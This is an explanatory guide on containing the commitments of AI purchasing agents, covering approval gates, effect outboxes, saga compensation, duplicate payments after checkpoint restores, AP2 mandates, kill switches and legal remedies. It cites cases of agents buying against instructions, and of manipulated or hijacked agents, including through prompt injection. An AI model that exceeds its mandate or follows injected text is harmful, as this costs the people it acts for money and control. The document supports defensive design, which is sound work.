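Email is harder to sort because an agent can accept a quotation in an ordinary message. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate messages to outsiders in R4, since deleting a message does not make the recipient forget it. Under that rule, the agent would need approval just to ask for a price. The operator can avoid this with the agreed order code described earlier, provided that only the gate can add it. The agent can then ask for quotations without approval, though it could still reveal private information in its messages.

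### Hold an order before sending it

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent actions, which change nothing outside; reversible ones; compensable ones, such as booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee; and irreversible ones. The paper uses these classes to explain why the timing of an action matters. If a user changes the instructions halfway through a task and the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with them, someone has to pay to compensate for it. It follows from the definitions that a cleverer agent cannot avoid that cost. The operator can reduce it only by using tools that are easier to reverse or by leaving the steps that are hard to undo until later.

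They also tested a method for handling such changes. It finds the earliest costly step that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes the work from there on and keeps everything before it. In simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks, it threw away an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid everything and started again. The results were about equally good, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. Because the tools were simulated, the tests didn't include suppliers refusing cancellations.

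*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing messages and orders in an "effect outbox" while the agent works on a private copy of its files. When the task is finished, the system checks the file changes and the outbox together, then releases or discards them. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) similarly proposes that an agent's effects become visible only after the required checks have passed.

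Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call would miss. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had permission to delete files but was about to delete more than a limit allowed. A purchasing agent could similarly send ten $900 orders when anything above $1,000 needs approval. A gate that checks each order separately would pass all ten, but a check of the whole outbox would show that they total $9,000.

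The system stopped all 45 risky tasks in the main test before they did harm. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed the rest. Chen and colleagues designed these tasks around the kinds of failure their system addresses, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how often it would miss something in a real business. On two standard tests of ordinary work, agents did about as well with the system as without it.

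An outbox does not help if the check relies on the same wrong information as the agent. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the agent's information first. It treats each new fact as tentative and blocks irreversible calls while such facts await confirmation. It checks the evidence for each fact, whether the fact is still current, whether it conflicts with others, and whether it depends on something already withdrawn. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of nine methods that caused no harmful refunds with any of the five models tested.

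A café manager's typing error could still get through. The system accepts a user's own input without requiring the usual level of confidence, so "400 kg" would pass the evidence check, though it might fail the conflict check if the agent had also stored the usual quantity. Li and colleagues acknowledge another limit that matters for contracts. Each tool has a fixed label, even though a refund that is reversible today may be final once it settles.

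### The last moment to withdraw for free

The class of an order changes in the same way. Suppose the café agent drafts a single order for 400 kg of coffee at $12 a kilo, when the cafés need only 40 kg. The roaster allows free cancellation until 5 p.m. on the next working day. After that he charges 25% of the price until he starts roasting, and then the full price.

| Time | What happens | Class | Cost of withdrawing |
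|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent drafts its acceptance of the roaster's quotation, and the gate holds it | R1 | Nothing |
| Monday, 14:00 | The manager approves the order without noticing the quantity | R1 | Nothing |
| Monday, 15:00 | The gate sends the order, which becomes binding | R2 | Nothing, under the roaster's terms |
| Tuesday, 17:00 | The free cancellation period ends | R2 | $1,200 from now on |
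| Thursday, 9:00 | The manager notices the quantity and cancels | R2 | $1,200 |
| Friday, 8:00 | Roasting would have begun | R4 | $4,800, less whatever the chain could use or resell |

The chain can withdraw for free until 5 p.m. on Tuesday. Until 3 p.m. on Monday it can do so with its own software, and after that it relies on the roaster's cancellation terms. If the roaster offered no free cancellation, the chain could withdraw for free only until the gate sent the order. The gate should therefore show the manager both times when it asks for approval.

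The hour between approval and sending gives the manager a chance to change her mind, but a longer hold helps only if someone checks the order again. During the hold, the quotation may expire or the last seats on a flight may sell, so the gate should check the price and availability again before it sends anything. An approval should cover only the exact order the manager saw. Chen and colleagues tie each approval to one action, one recipient and a limited time. Under that rule, if the agent changed the order at 2:30 p.m., the order would need a new approval.

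### Compensate once an order has gone out

Some tasks need several contracts, and the agent can't always delay them all until the end. A hotel booking may be pointless without a flight, but the flight may sell out while the agent waits for the hotel. The saga, the pattern described earlier that pairs each step with a compensating one, suits such tasks. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it in *SAGAS* because long database jobs were tying up records that other jobs needed.

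Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, set out the order in which a system of AI agents should compensate. Write T₁ to Tₙ for the steps of a task and C₁ to Cₙ for the actions that compensate for them. If step *j* fails, the system runs:

C*ⱼ₋₁*, C*ⱼ₋₂*, …, C₁

In their example, a user approves a trip to Germany, and the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the other four bookings in reverse order. It keeps the booking numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model's working memory, because models tend to lose track of them during long tasks.

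The order of the steps affects what a failure costs. Suppose the airline charges $150 to cancel the first flight, the railway charges $20 and both hotels cancel for free. If the system books all of these and then finds that the flight home is unavailable, the user pays $170 in cancellation fees. If it had reserved the hotels first, then bought both flights on one ticket and left the train until last, the same failure would have cost nothing. However, the hotel dates may need to change if the only flights are on other days.

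The published tests of SagaLLM give little evidence about real cancellations. Chang and Geng used planning puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner when one flight is late. When the flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 produced a plan that left the oven unattended, which the instructions prohibited. Such tests can show whether a system keeps track of its constraints, but not whether a hotel will refund a booking.

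Compensation can also undo too much. Waghmare and Sufi had a program reverse an agent's edit by restoring the whole file, which erased changes someone else had made since. Similarly, a manager who cancels a roaster's entire delivery to correct one faulty line also loses the 10 kg of decaf that a barista has added to it. She should ask the roaster to reduce only the faulty line.

### Restored agents can buy twice

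An agent restored from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) can repeat a purchase. Ordinary software guards against repeats by giving each request a unique reference, but this works only if the program sends the same reference when it repeats the request.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why AI agents break this protection. In its example, an agent transfers $500, crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It rewrites the request with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment and the recipient gets $1,000. In an experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. Setting the model to be as predictable as possible doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences can still change its output. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related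 faults in 12 widely used agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

Their proposed remedy adds a second model to the record of irreversible effects. After a restore, this model compares each new call with the record. If the call means the same thing as a recorded one, the agent gets the old reply and the system takes no outside action. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. The researchers had not yet built or tested this remedy. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a recovery system called Crab similarly gives a restored agent stored replies so it doesn't repeat completed actions.

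A simpler method is for the purchasing gate to give each purchase a reference based on the need, such as "coffee, November", instead of letting the agent invent one. If the restored agent writes a second order for November's coffee, however it words the order, the gate finds the first and holds the new one. The gate should also record which approvals the agent has used, because a restored agent may still have an old approval in its memory.

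If the gate crashes while sending an order, it may be unclear whether the order went out. Chen and colleagues' system then resends the order only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. For a coffee order, the manager can phone the roaster and ask.

### Keep approval requests few enough to read

All these systems hand some decisions to a person. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that people who have to approve every irreversible call will soon approve them without reading. He gives no measurements, but the SFGATE reporter who visited Andon Market had the impression that people there were approving Luna's decisions this way.

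In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their gate would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary task. At 100 tasks a day and a minute per request, someone would spend more than two and a half hours a day on approvals. Asking only about high-severity calls would have cut the requests by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 damaging calls. Chen and colleagues counted between 36 and 45 approval events in their 45 risky tasks, depending on how the approver responded. Neither study measured how carefully people read the requests.

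The review of the tool labels weakly suggests that people can miss errors when they approve proposals in batches. The reviewer approved an AI's proposals this way for 139 of his 148 ratings, and at least one was wrong because the AI had overlooked that a browser search tool could also write to a file. This was only one reviewer, but he was a co-author of the classification and had good reason to pay attention.

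Metere's solution is to check the agent's instructions and abilities in advance, so that people have to approve only what nobody has checked. A business can do this with suppliers. Suppose the café agent places 60 orders a month, 52 of them with suppliers whose terms the manager has already read, and each of those 52 would cost at most $30 to cancel. A monthly budget of $1,560 would cover cancelling all 52, so the gate can pass them automatically and the manager reads only the other eight.

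A request that reads only "Approve purchase from roaster?" is easy to approve without checking the order. The manager would be more likely to catch the extra zero if it read "400 kg, ten times last month's order. Free to cancel until Tuesday at 5 p.m., then $1,200." The operator can check whether she is reading the requests by occasionally adding a fake order with an obvious error, which the gate will never send. If she approves it, she probably has too many requests or too little information.

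The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In Metere's design, a request to a person counts as refused after a time limit. That is sensible for a new purchase but can be expensive for a cancellation. If the owner of the kitchenware shop is on holiday and the gate holds the notice to end her software subscription, it could renew for another year. The gate should pass an unanswered cancellation to a second person well before the deadline.

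## Give the agent authority that expires and that sellers can check

The gate applies rules that only the operator knows. If an order gets past it, a seller who noticed nothing unusual can generally hold the operator to the contract, because the agent had apparent authority. A limit protects the operator much better if the seller has seen it. The operator can give its agent a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what the agent may buy or agree to, within what limits and until when. The agent presents the mandate with its order, and the seller's software checks the order against it.

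### What the user and the seller sign

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open design for such mandates, in September 2025 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, the following April. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the user's permission in two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what method. In the worked example, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers but won't be there when the agent buys them:

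1. The agent drafts both mandates. They allow one pair, from one shop, for at most $200, and expire after an hour.
2. A program that contains no language model shows the drafts to the user, who approves and signs them.
3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a record of it, which lists one pair at $199 with 30-day returns.
4. The agent adds its own signature, which ties both mandates to that exact basket.
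5. The user's wallet provider checks the payment mandate before releasing the means of payment. The shop checks the checkout mandate before completing the sale.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A user who is present signs the final basket herself, so her mandates need no limits. In one variant, the company that provides the agent signs for the user after getting her consent, so sellers have to trust that company.

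Ordinary code carries out every check. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in an email takes control of an agent. They treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the signed limits to contain the damage. The limits in version 0.2, which AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out for the payment side, are these:

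| Limit | Where it appears | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers, products and quantities | Checkout mandate | The seller |
| Price of one payment | Payment mandate | The wallet provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Total budget, and number of repeat payments | Payment mandate | The same |
| Date of payment | Payment mandate | The same |
| Expiry of the agent's authority | Both mandates | Everyone who receives one |
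| Refunds | Only in the seller's signed basket | Nobody, unless someone adds a rule |
| Length of the contract, renewal and exit fee | Nowhere | Nobody |

Version 0.1 of AP2 let a user sign an "intent mandate" that included refundability among her conditions for a purchase, but version 0.2 has no such condition. The sneaker shop lists "30-day returns" as text in its basket, but the user never asked for them.

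The seller also doesn't normally see the price limit, because the agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet provider and only the checkout mandate to the seller. This keeps the user's budget private, but it weakens the user's position if the agent later agrees to a higher price by email, because the seller can truthfully say he knew of no limit. An operator that wants a limit to count against the seller should put it in the checkout mandate.

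### An hour of authority can create a three-year contract

The designers recommend giving a mandate the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task. That is good advice, but expiry limits only when the agent may make a contract, not how long the contract lasts.

Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop signs a mandate at 9:00 that expires at 10:00 and allows a payment of up to $8,000. At 9:40 the agent leases premises for three years at $8,000 a month. Only the first month's rent is due that day, so the payment is within the limit. The agent's authority ends at 10:00, but the shop still owes 35 payments, or $280,000. Few landlords will accept an AP2 mandate soon, but a software company could sell a three-year subscription this way.

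The limits on repeat payments don't solve this either. If the owner allows one payment a month and at most 12 in total, her wallet provider will refuse the thirteenth. But the landlord is still entitled to it, so the limit leaves her in arrears without shortening the lease.

According to the AP2 documentation, checking the limits keeps the worst financial outcome "strictly bounded", even when someone has manipulated the agent. This is true of payments made under the mandate, but not of what the user owes afterwards, because no standard limit covers that. Massar makes a related criticism in *Agentic Protocol Fragility*. He considers AP2 sound for a single transaction, but points out that the relationship between buyer and seller continues after it.

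A manager can close the gap for offers she already knows about. If a supplier gives its six-month and three-year plans different product codes, she can list only the six-month code in the checkout mandate. For offers the agent hasn't found yet, she needs limits on the contract itself.

### A mandate that limits the contract

Suppose the café chain wants its agent to arrange maintenance for the coffee machine at one café. A mandate could contain these fields:

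| Field | What the chain enters |
|---|---|
| Buyer | The café chain, under its registered name |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its digital key |
| Purpose | One maintenance contract for one café |
| Authority | From 9:00 to 10:00 today |
| Price | At most $300 a month |
| Maximum term | Six months from signing, including any notice period |
| Renewal | None, unless a person at the chain signs again |
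| Refundable only | A full refund if the chain cancels within nine days |
| Maximum exit cost | $400 on any day after that |
| Cumulative cap | $1,000 in exit costs across all the chain's maintenance contracts, of which it has used $500 |
| Revocation | The operations manager's phone number, and a web page that the seller must check just before accepting |
| Anything unclear | No contract until the operations manager approves it |

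The nine days allow for a weekly check of the agent's contracts and two days to react, as in the earlier calculation. The agent then finds three offers:

| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $240 | $290 | $270 |
| Length | 36 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| What happens at the end | It ends | It ends | It renews for six months unless the chain gives 60 days' notice |
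| Full refund | None | Within 14 days | Within 14 days |
| Highest exit cost later | $8,400, after the first payment | $290, one month's charge | $270 in the first six months, but $1,620 on renewal |
| With only a price limit and an expiry time | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| With the chain's mandate | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

If the mandate set only a price limit and an expiry time, an agent looking for the lowest price would choose offer A and commit the chain to $8,640. Under the full mandate, it can accept offer B, which costs $50 a month more. Before accepting B, it should ask the seller of offer C to remove the renewal clause, because C would then meet every condition and cost $20 a month less than B.

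Showing a seller these limits could weaken the chain's bargaining position, since a seller who knows that the agent can pay $300 has little reason to quote $270. AP2 reduces this problem by having the seller sign its basket before the agent presents a mandate. An agent that negotiates by email can follow the same order by getting a written quotation before it sends the limits. AP2 also lets an agent disclose only the parts of a mandate that the seller must check, so the chain could reveal the $500 left under its cap and keep the rest private.

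### Add the missing limits to AP2

Anyone can add a limit to AP2 by giving it a unique name and specifying what data it contains and how to test it. For the maximum term, the test could be:

latest date on which the chain could still owe a new charge − date of signing ≤ six months

A contract that renews automatically has no such latest date, so it would fail. The exit-cost test would compare $400 with the highest cost of leaving on any day after the refund period.

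These tests work only if the seller's basket states the end date, notice period, renewal and exit fee as data. AP2 leaves the contents of the basket to other standards, mainly the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which businesses can extend. A phrase such as "cancel any time" would not be enough, because a program can't calculate a fee from it.

The chain can start using its limits before every seller adopts them. Under AP2's rules, a seller whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat the mandate as failing. The seller can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket in person. At first, this would happen with nearly every seller, so the manager would approve most contracts herself. That defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous agent, though she would want to approve a contract with unusual terms.

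The seller still has an interest in the outcome of its own test, and a careless or dishonest seller could approve a three-year contract as if it lasted six months. The chain's gate should therefore run the same tests on the signed basket before the agent can sign. AP2's documentation suggests a similar arrangement, where ordinary code checks each mandate before using the agent's key. If the seller and the gate get different results, a person should read the contract.

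### Split purchases and shared caps

An agent can get around a per-contract limit by making several small contracts, as with the ten $900 orders described earlier. The cumulative cap prevents this, whether someone has manipulated the agent or the manager has asked for maintenance at ten cafés. Offer B would bring the chain's total to $790. The gate would refuse a second contract on the same terms because it would bring the total to $1,080.

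Once the agent has presented a mandate, AP2 also bars it from presenting that mandate for another purchase unless it receives a signed rejection. The standard limit on products doesn't let the agent spread one mandate over several baskets, partly because its designers have not settled how to prevent duplicate orders. But these rules apply to each mandate separately. If the manager signs five mandates with a $1,000 budget each, the agent can spend $5,000.

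Several agents can also break a shared cap without any of them breaking its own rules. Suppose two of the chain's agents check the register at the same moment, and each sees $500 left. Each signs a contract with an exit cost of $290, and the total reaches $1,080. To prevent this, the gate should reserve the amount before either agent signs:

1. The first agent asks for $290. The gate reserves it, and the total rises to $790.
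2. The second agent asks for $290. The gate refuses, because the total would be $1,080.
3. If the seller rejects the first order, the gate releases the $290 and the second agent can ask again.

The chain can't safely leave this to its wallet provider. To apply a total budget, a provider has to keep a running total of payments under the mandate, and it can count only the payments it sees. That total would leave out any contract paid through a different provider, and any contract on which the chain has paid nothing yet.

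Version 0.2 has no rules for an agent that passes part of its mandate to another agent. Until a later version adds them, the simplest policy is for a person to sign a separate mandate for each agent, with all the mandates counting towards one cap in the register.

### Sellers who ignore the mandate

A mandate has no effect on a seller that doesn't read it, and most sellers don't yet have the software to do so. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates are checked only if both the seller and the agent's platform have declared support for them. A seller that doesn't support mandates can return an error and send the user to its ordinary checkout. In July 2026 Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for AI agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots and found no verified use in a live business outside the companies developing it.

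For now, the café chain will probably have to email its limits to the roaster. The email can contain the same fields in plain English, and the chain should ask a person at the roastery to confirm them before the agent places its first order. The gate can then block orders to any supplier who has not confirmed the limits. This would exclude some sellers, and a person at the chain may have to buy from them instead.

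If a seller receives the mandate and accepts a contract that the mandate forbids, the chain has a much better legal argument than if the limit were only a private rule. In AP2, the seller's signed receipt identifies the mandate it received, so the seller can hardly deny having had it. Courts may still disagree about whether a business "knows" what only its software has read.

Sellers also need to know when an operator has withdrawn a mandate. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, which proposes an alternative to AP2, criticises AP2 because taking an agent off the approved list requires a manual update at every payment processor. A hijacked agent could keep buying in the meantime. The criticism uses terms from version 0.1 of AP2. The current documentation recommends short mandates, notifications and a way for users to manage active mandates, but AP2's list of checks for sellers doesn't include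 asking whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. This rarely matters for a one-hour mandate, but the chain's revocation field should require the check for a standing order that runs for a year.

### Card networks and banks want to see what the shopper allowed

Card companies are working on a similar problem. EMVCo, the body that maintains common standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let sellers, card issuers and networks find out what a consumer had authorised an agent to do. These parties don't routinely exchange that information today.

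*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have also released products for managing the risks of AI agents, and are developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with the payments company Ant International. Identifying an agent does not limit the contracts it can make. A seller could confirm that the agent belongs to the café chain and still sell it a three-year plan.

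Any system attached to a card payment has a further weakness for business contracts, which can become binding before any money is paid. When the café agent accepted the roaster's quotation by email, it agreed to buy $57,600 of coffee without paying anything. A card network would have had nothing to check until the first invoice. AP2's checkout mandate can reach the seller earlier, if the seller asks for one.

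Banks have been slower to act. In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for purchases by agents. By then, payment companies were already introducing products (Pizzolato, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, 2026). In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). An agent could also get access to more of the customer's account than a simple purchase requires.

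### Who pays for a purchase outside the mandate

Even a perfect record doesn't determine who bears the loss. Aashis Luitel, who described the agent that bought a shirt against instructions, made this criticism of AP2 in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026). AP2's records can show what each participant saw, but that may not help a customer whose agent bought something she never approved.

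If the shop had required a mandate for the shirt, it should have refused the sale, because the customer had signed nothing that allowed a purchase. But Luitel points out that a shop may instead accept an access token, a digital pass that the customer approved weeks earlier. The shop then never sees the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider. He argues that each purchase needs a signed record linking the customer, the agent and the task, with limits that every company involved can check before acting.

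Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But according to Luitel, it would not expressly require records that connect the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service.

AP2's designers say in their published FAQ that they aim to give payment networks evidence for assigning responsibility, but they don't claim to settle who pays. A network can compare what the user signed with what the agent bought. Version 0.1 included a guide to the evidence in several kinds of dispute, including purchases outside the user's limits, and a warning that each network would set its own liability rules. Version 0.2 explains how to check that the mandates and receipts in a dispute are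 intact and belong together, but not how a network should use them to resolve it. PayPal, which supports AP2, expects responsibility to fall on the user, the seller or the card issuer rather than on the agent.

That list leaves out the company that provides the agent. At the Clearing House conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Such a rule would give providers a strong reason to enforce limits, and mandates would prove what the instructions were. Visa's October rules, described earlier, instead make cardholders responsible for what an agent payment provider does.

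A signed mandate can also be evidence against the operator. If the café agent signs the three-year maintenance plan under a mandate that limits only the price, the seller can produce the chain's signature as proof that the chain authorised the purchase. The chain might have had a better case with no mandate, because it could have argued that the seller should have asked whether the agent was allowed to agree to three years.

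## Stop the agent and unwind what it agreed

An operator that finds a fault in its agent has to prevent new contracts and deal with the existing ones. Switching everything off prevents new contracts but can make the existing ones more expensive. The agent may have been monitoring a hedge, paying rent or tracking renewal dates, and nobody else may know these jobs need doing.

### What to do on the first day

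An operator with a gate between the agent and its tools can work in this order:

1. Set the gate to hold every outgoing message, order, payment and signature. The agent can still read.
2. Give its urgent duties to a person or a simpler system.
3. Revoke its mandates and its access to cards, email, signing services and supplier accounts, and do the same for any sub-agents.
4. Tell the other parties, starting with anyone who has an unanswered offer.
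5. Copy the logs, mailbox and memory before anyone repairs the agent.
6. List every open commitment, including offers that a seller could still accept.
7. Decide whether to keep each commitment or leave it, and how.

Without a gate, the operator has to revoke access first, then cover the duties as quickly as it can. Changing a password may not be enough, because an access token the agent already holds can keep working until it expires or someone cancels it. If the agent holds the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, someone has to copy the key before deleting the agent's memory, or nobody will be able to reach the money.

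The agent may still seem authorised to suppliers until they read a notice that it isn't. But a notice to "ignore all orders from this account" could also sound like a refusal to honour existing contracts. Under US sales law, a supplier can treat a clear refusal as a breach and claim damages before the next delivery is due. A safer notice rejects future orders, withdraws any open offers, and gives a date by which someone will write about existing orders.

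The records may support a claim of mistake. A log that shows an instruction to buy 40 kg and an order for 400 kg would help the café chain, but restoring the agent from a backup could erase it. US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. The model's provider may hold some of the logs and delete them after a few weeks, so the operator should ask for them early.

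The list starts with the register. To find anything missing from it, someone should search the agent's sent messages, signing account and bank statements, then ask the main suppliers which orders are open.

### Hand over the agent's duties before switching it off

For the kitchenware shop, the agent's duties might look like this:

| Duty | What happens if nobody does it | Temporary replacement |
|---|---|---|
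| Watching the euro hedge | Each one-cent fall in the euro costs $2,000, and nobody notices | The owner, and an instruction to the bank to close the hedge if the euro reaches $1.05 |
| Giving notice on the software subscription | It renews for a year, at $3,000 | A calendar reminder for two people |
| Paying the rent | Late fees, and perhaps the loss of the lease | A standing payment from the shop's bank account |
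| Reading the inbox | Deadlines for objecting to an order pass | An employee |

None of these replacements needs AI. The agent can draft the list of duties while the gate holds its messages, but a person should check the list against the contracts.

Trading firms have a similar problem when a computer loses its connection to an exchange. Many exchanges offer to cancel the firm's waiting orders automatically. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends making this cancellation optional because it can add to a firm's risk (*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards*, 2024). For example, a firm that owns shares may have a waiting order to sell them if the price falls. If the exchange cancels that order, the firm still owns the shares but has lost its protection.

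An automatic exit can fail too. NexusFi, a site for traders, describes a trader whose program reached its daily loss limit in December 2022 while holding 14 stock-index futures contracts. The kill switch, a control that stops an automated system from acting further, tried to sell them, but the exchange was rejecting that type of order during a central bank announcement. The program waited for a confirmation, never received one, and shut down, leaving the trader with all 14 contracts and nothing managing them. This is only one trader's story, but it shows why someone should confirm that a position has closed before turning off the program that manages it.

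Sometimes the operator can't wait for a handover. Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, far more than any missed deadline would have cost. An operator should also cut access immediately if an attacker controls the agent. But if the agent places one order a day and the gate is holding its messages, the operator loses almost nothing by spending an hour on the handover.

### What a kill switch cancels

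EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every trading venue it uses. The UK kept the same wording after leaving the EU, as *Resilience of Trading Systems* shows. The article doesn't cover executed orders, so the firm still owns whatever it bought. If Knight had pressed such a switch after 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

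Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff lacked this information when they searched for the fault. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, one decision must be enough to withdraw every order, or any subset of them, immediately, but the firm doesn't need a single button for all its systems.

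A companion regulation for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (the British regulator FCA's copy), does cover completed trades. It requires a venue to be able to cancel transactions when the venue's own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. That provision doesn't help a firm whose own program has gone wrong.

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, focuses on stopping bad orders before they reach the market. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an inappropriate price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule requires a review at least once a year and an annual certification by the chief executive, but it has no provision on unwinding a position.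 The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that an "order" includes any firm indication of willingness to buy or sell, so the controls also cover offers not yet accepted.

The exchanges' own switches have gaps that a firm needs to know about beforehand. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, CME's switch cancels most waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it doesn't cancel mass quotes, which are prices that a firm posts in bulk. It also leaves waiting orders in place while a market is closed. A firm that uses the switch can't place a new hedge through the same connection. On Cboe's futures exchange, cancelling waiting orders is optional, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. After using the switch, a firm has to either get the exchange's trade desk to reset it or wait for the system to restart for the next trading segment.

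A less drastic control blocks orders that increase risk and allows those that reduce it. FIA's description of kill switches includes this option, and the trade publication Hedgeweek advises funds to ask whether their broker offers a "close only" mode. A purchasing gate could have a similar mode that lets cancellations through and holds everything else. But a faulty agent could still do damage, for example by cancelling the shop's fire insurance, so a person should approve each cancellation.

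### Contracts that run as code

Some agreements run as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. Many independent computers keep copies of the blockchain and run the program. Suppose the café agent puts $12,000 into a smart contract that pays the roaster $1,000 a month. Switching off the agent doesn't stop the payments, because the agent's computer doesn't make them. If the program instead waits for the agent to confirm each delivery, switching off the agent could leave the money stuck.

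The chain can stop the program only if the program's developers included a way to stop it, such as a pause function, and the chain or someone willing to help has the key. Many public smart contracts have no such function. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court case, concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change the code. The programs kept running after the US Treasury imposed sanctions, and the court concluded that nobody could own or control them.

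An operator may still be able to limit the damage. If the smart contract takes each payment from the agent's wallet as it falls due, the operator can empty the wallet or cancel the contract's permission to withdraw from it. Neither step recovers money the agent has already deposited. If the agreement was invalid, the operator can also sue the roaster for a refund, because a court can order the roaster to return the money even if it can't stop the smart contract.

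Article 36 of the EU Data Act includes a rule about stopping smart contracts, but it covers few purchases because it applies only to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it requires access controls, a way to end or interrupt the program safely, an archive of the transactions and code, and consistency with the underlying agreement. It would cover a smart contract that runs an agent's subscription to a supplier's sales data, but not one that only pays for coffee.

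Article 36 was still in force at the start of December 2026, but it may soon be deleted. The European Commission proposed deleting it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, would also delete it. That draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says the safe termination requirement may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. A draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee warns that the deletion would remove minimum safeguards (European Parliament, 2026).

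The package's part on AI rules has been in force since July, but its amendments to the Data Act are not yet law (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21. Negotiations can start once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Whatever happens to Article 36, an operator should therefore ask for the agreement itself to include a pause function, a named person who can use it and a fixed end date.

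### Six ways to deal with a contract

For an ordinary contract, the operator has these choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perform it | The operator can use or resell what it receives for more than the saving from leaving | The resale price falls |
| Cancel it | The contract or the law gives a right to cancel | The operator misses a deadline or condition |
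| Assign it | Someone else wants the premises or goods | The operator may still owe the money if the new party doesn't pay |
| Negotiate an exit | The other side can easily find another customer | Talks drag on while payments continue |
| Offset it | A market exists for the opposite position or for the goods | The operator locks in today's loss |
| Break it and pay damages | Damages would cost less than every other choice | A lawsuit, an uncertain bill and a worse reputation |

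Breaking a contract is sometimes the cheapest choice because courts in the US and England normally order the party that broke it to pay damages rather than perform it. But they do order performance in some cases, such as sales of land, and in Germany a party can usually insist on it. Even where damages are the normal remedy, if a café breaks a contract with one roaster, others may want payment in advance.

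Damages depend on the seller's loss. Suppose the pan supplier would have made $18,000 in profit on the shop's remaining $60,000 of orders. If he can get as many pans as his customers want, a sale to someone else doesn't replace the shop's, and he may claim the full $18,000. This is less than the $24,000 cancellation fee, but the contract may make the fee payable on any early exit, and a court would probably enforce it if it was a reasonable estimate of the supplier's loss. The owner would then owe the full fee plus legal costs. She might do better to offer $20,000 immediately, which the supplier might accept to avoid a dispute.

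### How mitigation reduces the bill

Under the rule of mitigation, a seller usually can't recover losses that he could reasonably have avoided. In *Rockingham County v. Luten Bridge Co.* (1929), a North Carolina county hired a company to build a bridge, then told it to stop. The company had spent about $1,900 by then, but it kept building and claimed more than $18,000. A federal appeals court held that the company couldn't charge for work done after the notice, although the county had broken the contract and still owed damages for the company's earlier costs and lost profit.

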